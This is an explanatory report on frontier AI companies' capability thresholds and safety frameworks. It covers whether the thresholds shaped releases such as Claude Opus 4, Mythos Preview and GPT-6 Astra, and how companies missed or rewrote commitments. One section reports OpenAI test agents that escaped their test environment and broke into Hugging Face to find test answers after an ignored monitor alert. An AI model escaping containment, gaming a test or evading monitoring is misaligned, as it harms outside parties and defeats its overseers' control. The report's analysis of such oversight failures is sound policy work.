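### Would federal law replace the states' laws?

The dispute over whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws may matter as much as the choice of thresholds. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would pre-empt them.

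*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute's response to Cantwell's plan, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. This objection is weaker for frontier models than for most AI products, because the laws in force or about to take effect cover only a handful of very large companies and require much the same documents. It would be stronger if states began to set their own thresholds, since a developer can't easily release a different model in each state.

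In their September letter opposing pre-emption, the campaign groups warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. A federal statute that copied SB 53 and overrode other state AI laws, for example, would cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that they were turning their attention to AI's most serious dangers. A bill with public thresholds is more likely to pass than it was a year earlier, but the president, who has so far preferred voluntary agreements, would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override his veto.

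## When has a threshold changed what a company released?

Capability thresholds have changed several releases, mostly by adding safeguards to models that still went on sale. The clearest example of a threshold delaying a release is OpenAI's Astra, which reached its first customers 27 days after the company said the model might be Critical. Anthropic's two most conspicuous decisions to hold models back, in April and November 2026, did not follow from any threshold in its policy. No company has publicly said that it cancelled a model for crossing a threshold.

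### A test for influence

A threshold influenced a release only if the company would otherwise have acted differently. Companies have good reason to credit their own policies, so their word is not enough. The evidence is stronger if the company specified its response before it saw the test results, because it can always write a rule afterwards to fit a decision it has already made. It is also stronger if the company gave up something, such as sales, research time or computing power, because a company needs no rule to make it do something easy or profitable.

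The hardest question is whether the company would have done the same thing without the threshold. Nobody can observe that, but some comparisons give indirect evidence. A company may launch two models on the same day when only one has crossed a threshold. A rival may face the same danger without having a threshold for it. Or a company may change its rules for one model within a day of a test result, but not for its others.

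The effects also vary in severity. The mildest is adding safeguards for all users. A company may also limit some of the model's abilities to selected customers, delay the release, or cancel it. A single threshold can have several of these effects at once, and the evidence may be much stronger for some than for others.

### Extra safeguards for biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day with the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

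Anthropic had tied ASL-3 to this kind of danger since 2023, although it narrowed the security part of the standard shortly before the launch. The safeguards also have drawbacks, since the classifiers take computing power to run and sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. The threshold is the best explanation for these classifiers because they screen for chemical and biological weapons, the danger it covers, and not for misuse in general, as they might if Anthropic were only giving a stronger model more protection. There is no sign that the threshold delayed the model.

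Anthropic kept using the ASL-3 classifiers after first adopting them as a provisional response to one uncertain test result. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company has used them with all its recent frontier models.

OpenAI took a similar precaution two months after Opus 4, when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The product can use a web browser and other software to carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. A month earlier, when it saw its models approaching the threshold, OpenAI had announced preparations that included stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security.

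OpenAI's own statement dates that announcement to June 2025 and gives the level as High, the lower of the two. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, writes that OpenAI tightened its biology controls "in June" as its models neared the top level, which a reader in August 2026 would take to mean June 2026. The June 2025 controls and the July launch are one case, in which OpenAI described its response before launching the product. That is fairly good evidence that the threshold shaped the safeguards, though a little weaker than the evidence for Opus 4, because OpenAI launched no similar product alongside it for comparison and Anthropic had just set an example that would have been awkward to ignore.

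More than a year later, OpenAI was still applying the High rating as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra passed the company's warning level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. The safeguards had also become stricter. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also blocked nearly 5% of harmless requests, up from 1%, which is enough to be a nuisance for a biologist who uses the model all day.

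Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025 to subscribers on its most expensive plan. The model triggered Google's early warning for help with weapons of mass destruction, and Google added safeguards as a precaution. Releasing it on that plan is weak evidence of caution, because the model was slow and expensive to run. There is no clear public case of Google delaying or cancelling a model because of a Critical Capability Level. This may mean that the levels have had little effect, or that Google prepared its safeguards early enough to launch on schedule. Google's public documents do not show which.

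### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, this was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely.

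Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software, according to its *System Card* (2026). No capability threshold required the decision. A footnote says it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the policy had no cyber threshold at the time.

The rest of the system card supports the footnote. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against the dangers its policy does cover and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It judged that the risk from novel biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It also found that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its policy would therefore have allowed Anthropic to put Mythos Preview on general sale.

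Anthropic gave up most of the revenue from its best model by withholding it, so the decision meets the test's requirement that the response be costly. It fails the other parts of the test because Anthropic's policy had not specified this response and no threshold required it. A reader who knew only the date, the danger and the restriction would probably have credited the policy by mistake.

Even so, Anthropic's lower biological threshold did affect part of the same release, since it led to Mythos Preview's blocking classifiers for biological weapons. For cyberattacks, the company monitored partners' conversations but did not block them, because defenders needed the model's full ability.

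The policy probably also helped indirectly. The biological threshold had given Anthropic a strong reason to build its classifiers, and its cyber monitors use a similar method. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, the company used such monitors to put a model of the same class on general sale. Vetted partners received the new model as Claude Mythos 5, and everyone else received it as Claude Fable 5, which has added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When these detect a cyber task, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The public therefore received most of the new model's abilities, but Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

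The biological threshold led Anthropic to build a tool that it later used against cyber risks. This effect is much weaker than that of a rule requiring the company to restrict a cyber-capable model, because Anthropic could have chosen not to use the tool for this purpose.

Fable 5 also shows why a safeguard's commercial cost matters. Besides the classifiers for weapons and hacking, Anthropic added some that detect people using the model to develop other frontier AI systems. Anthropic says these are meant to avoid speeding up developers who may have weaker safeguards. They also hinder competitors, whom Anthropic's terms of service already forbid from using Claude for this purpose. The safety argument may be sincere, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to add these classifiers.

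Anthropic again released a model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Timing complicates the case of Astra, which should be easier because OpenAI's framework does have a cyber threshold. OpenAI reached that threshold less than three weeks after admitting to the worst security incident in its history of testing models.

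In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. To test their full ability, it had weakened the models' refusals and switched off the filters that protect its products. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to the test. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

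A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI earlier, on 27 June, to suspicious activity by agents, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The company reacted to the breach before any model had reached the Critical level. It stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Some of the paused training was for Astra, which had played no part in the breach.

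OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a cancellation, but it does not count as one because OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype, and it acted because of what the model had done, not because a test had placed it above a threshold.

### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI's evaluations of Astra in early August showed a large advance in programming and hacking. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and it said so publicly the next day. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights.

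Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release, so a secret government order is an unlikely explanation. Constantin suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed down because of what its own model could do.

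On 18 August, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still paused, and that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, did not restart until 28 August.

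On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, partly because of its attacks on a browser and an operating system. Astra received no expert guidance beyond the goal. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the testers then found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they told Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. That took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

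The evidence for a Critical rating was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers explicitly to hardened targets, so OpenAI could have cited this result to justify a lower rating. It chose Critical, which required more of the company, and UK AISI's later tests supported that choice.

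Astra reached its first customers on 3 September. The delay is hard to measure because OpenAI had announced no earlier date. The statement on 7 August could have delayed the first release by at most 27 days, the time between the two. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI had only just begun to assess Astra's cyber abilities and would have needed time to finish testing and prepare a launch anyway. OpenAI says only that it "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks.

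### What customers received

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defence. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, a level of the programme with looser restrictions for vetted users.

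For subscribers, the more obvious limits were ordinary usage quotas. Notebookcheck reports that the Plus plan included limited use of Astra in OpenAI's tools for work and programming. The Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, also included it in normal chat, with 50 or 200 messages a week depending on the price. Nothing connects these quotas to the threshold, and they probably reflect the cost of running the model.

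The safeguards affected ordinary use in other ways. A new monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a task. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

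The system card also compares how often the models complete sensitive security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a working demonstration of an attack on a known flaw | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test a system's defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

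The Critical rating added much less to the restrictions on customers than the launch announcements might suggest. The gap between the two kinds of access to Astra is very large, but it is almost the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated only High. OpenAI was already reserving these abilities for vetted users before it rated any model Critical. For Astra, it tightened the standard version slightly and began with a smaller group of testers.

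Those restrictions still cost OpenAI some business, because limiting Astra's strongest cyber functions to a handful of partners meant turning away customers it was seeking, at least for a while. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new head of sales.

Outside experts mostly welcomed the slowdown. However, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Nick Mo, the head of a security company, who objects that criminals can already use open models with their refusals removed, so limits on legitimate customers mainly hurt defenders. If Mo is right, the restrictions may do little good, whether or not the threshold caused them.

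### Was it the threshold or the incident?

OpenAI's accounts make it possible to separate many of the steps it took that summer, because it gave dates and reasons for them.

| Step | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face breach |
| Stronger isolation of research systems from the internet | Hugging Face breach |
| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face breach |
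| Monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools | Critical threshold |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the strictest security standard | Critical threshold |
| Hold on the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Smaller initial group for advanced cyber functions | Critical threshold, added to an existing practice |

The two monitoring rules are the best evidence in this case. After the breach, OpenAI monitored GPT-5.6 Sol and all stronger models during training and tests that involved tools. After 7 August, it extended this monitoring to every use of tools by Astra, but not by GPT-5.6 Sol. The test result can explain this difference, but the breach cannot, because it had affected the rules for both models.

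The speed of the decision also suggests that the threshold mattered. OpenAI made a public announcement and began a partial pause within days of getting new test results. Its framework already contained a rule for models at the Critical level, so staff did not have to persuade the company from scratch that a dangerous result should interrupt an important project. But the framework had not specified the safeguards for that level, so OpenAI still had to decide what its response would involve.

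The launch is harder to attribute to the threshold. After the breach, OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had released a model much better at hacking without extra precautions, whatever its framework required. Anthropic had also shown in April that a company might restrict such a model without a rule requiring it. So OpenAI would probably have delayed the release somewhat and limited access even without a threshold.

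However, the models involved in the breach had been running without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, and OpenAI says its later tests suggest that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. A company responding only to the breach would therefore have had more reason to fix its test environments than to restrict its customers.

On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models from the same family. It rated both as High in cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models, not the full set it had built for Astra. The breach was equally recent for all three models, so the difference fits the view that the Critical rating led OpenAI to add Astra's extra safeguards. The comparison is imperfect because the two cheaper models are also less capable, and a sensible company might have given them fewer safeguards anyway.

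John Strand, the owner of a security firm, makes a different objection in Muncaster's article. He says AI companies had warned others about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier and then failed to apply them in their own work. The chronology partly supports him. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored only some of its training and testing. After 7 August, it monitored all of Astra's use of tools. The threshold led to a stricter rule for Astra, but the rules for everything else changed only because of an attack on another company.

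### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's most recent decision to hold back a model superficially resembles the Astra case. In his 30 November essay, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring and controls. Johnson puts the delay at six weeks, which would end around 11 January 2027. Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by then.

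The delay is likely to be expensive, since it affects both Anthropic's sales and its own research. Amodei described such delays as costly, and competitors were releasing new models in the same month. Anthropic delayed the release because the safeguards were not ready, which is closer to the original idea of an if-then commitment than most of what companies have done under their frameworks.

But Anthropic did not attribute the delay to any threshold in its policy. It said it was worried about misuse by customers and unauthorised actions such as hacking, whereas the policy's promises to delay concern automated research. Nothing Anthropic has published about the delay supports the idea that automated research was the real reason, though METR's findings in that area might lead someone to suspect it.

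Amodei instead describes the company's recent steps as voluntary moves towards the legislation he was proposing. This suggests another motive, since an executive who asks Congress to slow the industry down is more persuasive if his own company has just accepted a delay. Even if the delay served that purpose, it may still have been necessary for safety.

Amodei mentioned a "standard" for the classifiers. If Anthropic had set a minimum level of performance before it tested them, an internal rule did hold back the release, much as a published threshold would. But outsiders do not know what the standard was, when the company set it or how far the classifiers fell short, so they could not have predicted the delay. Nor will they be able to tell in January whether the classifiers have met the standard or Anthropic has lowered it.

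Together with Mythos Preview, the November delay is good evidence that a company may restrict or postpone a dangerous model without a published threshold. It is weaker evidence that thresholds are unnecessary, because both decisions came from one company whose leaders had publicly committed to caution, and both concerned hacking, where a model's abilities are easy to demonstrate. The result might be different at a less cautious company, or for a danger that is harder to test, such as biological weapons.

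### The cases compared

The ratings in the last column apply the test only to the action shown. Astra appears twice because the evidence is stronger for its development than for its release.

| Case | Threshold | Evidence | Action | Delay | Strength of the causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's lower chemical and biological threshold | Anthropic could not rule it out | ASL-3 safeguards | None known | Strong: a sibling model launched without them |
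| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's High level in biology | No definitive evidence; a precaution | Extra safeguards, announced in June 2025 | None known | Fairly strong |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Google DeepMind's level for weapons of mass destruction | An early warning, not a confirmed crossing | Extra safeguards | None known | Moderate |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None for cyberattacks | Attacks on unknown flaws in major software | Access for vetted partners only | Nine weeks until a comparable model went on general sale | None: Anthropic says its policy did not require it |
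| Astra's development, August 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule it out on 7 August and confirmed it on 1 September | Partial pause and monitoring of all tool use | Several weeks for some work | Strong |
| Astra's release, September 2026 | The same | The same | Phased launch, with advanced cyber functions for a few testers | At most 27 days after the August statement | Moderate: the Hugging Face breach and earlier restrictions explain part of it |
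| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | None named | Misuse classifiers below an undisclosed internal standard | Postponed release and limited internal use | Six weeks, possibly more | Weak |

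## When have companies missed or rewritten their commitments?

Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a safety framework ten months after the deadline. Several companies with frameworks released models before publishing the accompanying safety reports. A watchdog group accuses OpenAI of repeatedly breaking its own framework, and therefore California law. OpenAI denies this. Companies also rewrote some commitments before any breach occurred. The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

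### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that eight of the twenty failed to do so, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no published framework and no explanation for six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR counts neither document as a policy for severe risks.

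The count of twelve frameworks dates from December 2025, and no later public count includes a thirteenth. Mistral AI and IBM may have unpublished frameworks. Both signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk but lets the company send it to the AI Office without publishing it in full. A company could therefore comply with the Code without keeping its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

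The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks that month, and Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and it took six months to publish the finished version it had promised within three.

### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Three releases in 2025 drew complaints because the public could use a model before reading about its risks, or never got a report.

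Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first version was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. The model became generally available in June, so the card was early by that definition. But members of the public were already using the model before the card was published, and calling a release experimental does not change the model's risks.

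OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. The company said the model did not need one because it was not at the frontier. This is a reasonable defence if OpenAI has already fully tested a stronger model, though it leaves the company to decide which models are at the frontier.

xAI had the longest gap, releasing Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and publishing a model card on 20 August. An adviser to the company said in July that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it did not release the results until the August model card.

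When a report was late, nobody outside the company could check for several weeks whether it had applied its framework, and by then the model was on sale. The company may still have run its tests. A large developer that repeated xAI's delay today would risk a fine under SB 53.

### The White House pledges of 2023

The best systematic evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises covers the eight commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, two months before the first framework. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following year. The commitments contain no capability thresholds, but they include testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, which the frameworks later built on.

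In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on each. Two researchers scored every item independently, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Share of indicators met | Companies |
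|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies' average score was a little over half. They did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure can be right. Five companies scored above zero and none scored more than two-thirds, so the average can't exceed 21%.

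The highest average, 92% for watermarking and related ways of tracing AI-made content, is inflated because many of the companies make no audio or image models and so met the commitment without doing anything. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%.

A company could score zero without breaking a promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that it kept the promise. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and companies have good reasons to keep some security practices secret. Several signatories also develop few models of their own, so a promise to protect unreleased weights hardly applied to them. But the scoring was generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

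The scores are based on documents and include no replies from the companies. *MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven signatories about their commitments a year after they signed, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

These scores don't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models would score well without changing its behaviour. According to the paper, the first seven signatories may have scored higher (69% on average, against 45% for the next eight) because the commitments suited the way they already worked. The result on model weights is more worrying for the capability frameworks, because a thief can remove a model's safeguards and most companies had published no evidence that they could prevent theft.

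### Did OpenAI break California's law?

SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties in January 2026. The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

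OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

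Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, disputed that the text was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks alone. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

OpenAI's interpretation may be a sensible rule, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to do much damage on its own initiative. But SB 53 makes it easy for a company that wants a different rule to amend its framework. OpenAI instead kept the old wording and explained what it meant in the document announcing the launch. Anthropic did something similar when it decided that its threshold for novel weapons should not apply to Opus 4.7 "at face value". Reinterpretation is harder to track than amendment because the text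 stays the same and no changelog records the new meaning.

The second allegation, made in September 2026, depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets its legal duties, with risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category, but then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra with system cards that mentioned no tiers.

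OpenAI again said it was confident that it was in compliance. It pointed out that it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document only explains how its practices fit the regulations. That answers part of the complaint, since Astra's Critical rating covers cybersecurity at least as thoroughly as a tier would. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had demonstrated at Hugging Face in July.

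OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately. If so, it could have followed its framework, but it would still have to show that its published reports summarised the results properly. Omitting loss of control matters legally because it is one of the catastrophic risks in SB 53. The law's catastrophic risks don't include manipulation, so omitting it would be a breach only if the framework promised an assessment that OpenAI never made.

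Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the first case was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He has a point, because the law lets a company write its own rules and change them at will, so it should rarely need to break them. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. The two OpenAI cases fit that pattern, but a watchdog looks for violations, not for commitments that companies kept. As a counterexample, OpenAI partly paused Astra's development in the same year, at considerable cost.

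In February the California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. By August it had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September it served OpenAI with a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in mid-November.

The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while testing dangerous models. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with already public material. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face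 told it about the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit's cover page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other statutes. Even if it doesn't, under the suit's theory a company's public safety assurances can mislead people, so a prosecutor could use a broken promise against the company without first proving that it violated SB 53.

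### Two changes in the spring of 2025

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. OpenAI added its marginal-risk clause to its framework in April 2025. In its defence, OpenAI can point to the conditions attached to the clause, and there is no public sign that the company has ever used it. OpenAI had not yet rated any model High when it made the change, so the clause did not allow a launch that the earlier framework would have blocked.

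Anthropic's change the following month is harder to defend. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The new version no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who already has access to the systems that handle a model's weights.

Anthropic disclosed the amendment and treated it as a matter of scope, since ASL-3 was meant to address criminals and similar groups, not the most capable attackers. Insiders are also very hard to defend against, so a company might reasonably leave them to a higher level. However, Anthropic made the change shortly before it had to meet the standard for the first time, and that timing gave people reason to ask whether it was weakening the standard in order to meet it.

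### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic rewrote its whole policy on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, led the work. In earlier versions, Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release potentially catastrophic models until its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped that language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, lists the other main changes.

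| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and release | No general commitment to pause |
| Security at RAND's level 4 | Anthropic's own requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated research | Lower threshold at replacing an entry-level remote researcher, upper one at a dramatic acceleration | A single threshold, at two years of progress in one |
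| Proof of safety for automated research | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | A "strong argument" recommended to the industry |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No category | New category |
| Public reporting | Mostly system cards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Roadmap of dated goals |

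Anthropic's rewrite weakened its promises about future safeguards but kept the existing ASL-3 protections. It also added a promise to match a competitor's safeguards if they prove more effective and cost about the same.

Those promises had always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the exception by letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act.

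Williams and Freund describe how version 3.0 reversed Anthropic's starting point. The old policy began with strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals did not follow. Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same result in a race with careless competitors, but only the old one would have required Anthropic to invoke an exception publicly and defend it.

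### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped to build expensive safeguards while others continued, it says, the world would be little safer and the company would lose its influence and its ability to study the best models. Some of the safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest of RAND's security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

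Two hopes behind Anthropic's 2023 policy had also not been met. Federal action on AI safety had been slow, and test results near the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade others of the danger. Anthropic even supported a large laboratory trial of biological risk, but stronger models arrived before it produced results.

The second argument is that a company has a strong reason not to declare a threshold crossed if it must then pause or pay for very costly safeguards. In Williams and Freund's account of the company's reasoning, the old policy could therefore have misled the public about the risk. Anthropic says that it could also have defined the remaining higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

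The incentive argument is candid and probably right. A company tempted to misjudge its own thresholds can reduce the consequences of crossing them or let someone else make the judgement. Anthropic mostly did the first in version 3.0, though the argument also supports the second. The temptation remains because the policy still includes promises to delay that depend on a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic was already close to by the summer of 2026.

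The collective-action argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. Anthropic could well lose its place at the frontier if it halted indefinitely, but it might not if it delayed for several weeks. In November 2026, it chose to accept a delay of that length while its competitors were still releasing models. This suggests that Anthropic could have kept a limited promise, such as delaying for a fixed period while it finished its safeguards, though it doesn't refute the argument.

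### The critics' case and GovAI's verdict

The most serious criticism of version 3.0 is that people had relied on the earlier promise to pause. Anthropic presented the pause as firm, with an exception in a footnote, and employees, policymakers and other companies believed it was firm. Williams and Freund accept that many people read the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky has called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" the biggest change in the new version, but critics reply that the commitment was more than implied.

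An if-then commitment works only if others believe the company will keep it. A government may delay regulation because developers have promised to stop, and it will have waited for nothing if they abandon that promise when keeping it would hurt their business.

Zhang and colleagues report a different objection from METR's policy director, who called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI and worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. When a report every few months replaces a fixed threshold, no one has to say that a model has crossed it, and the risk can rise a little from one report to the next without any single report causing alarm.

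GovAI's two analysts were negative at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which they had never thought likely. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

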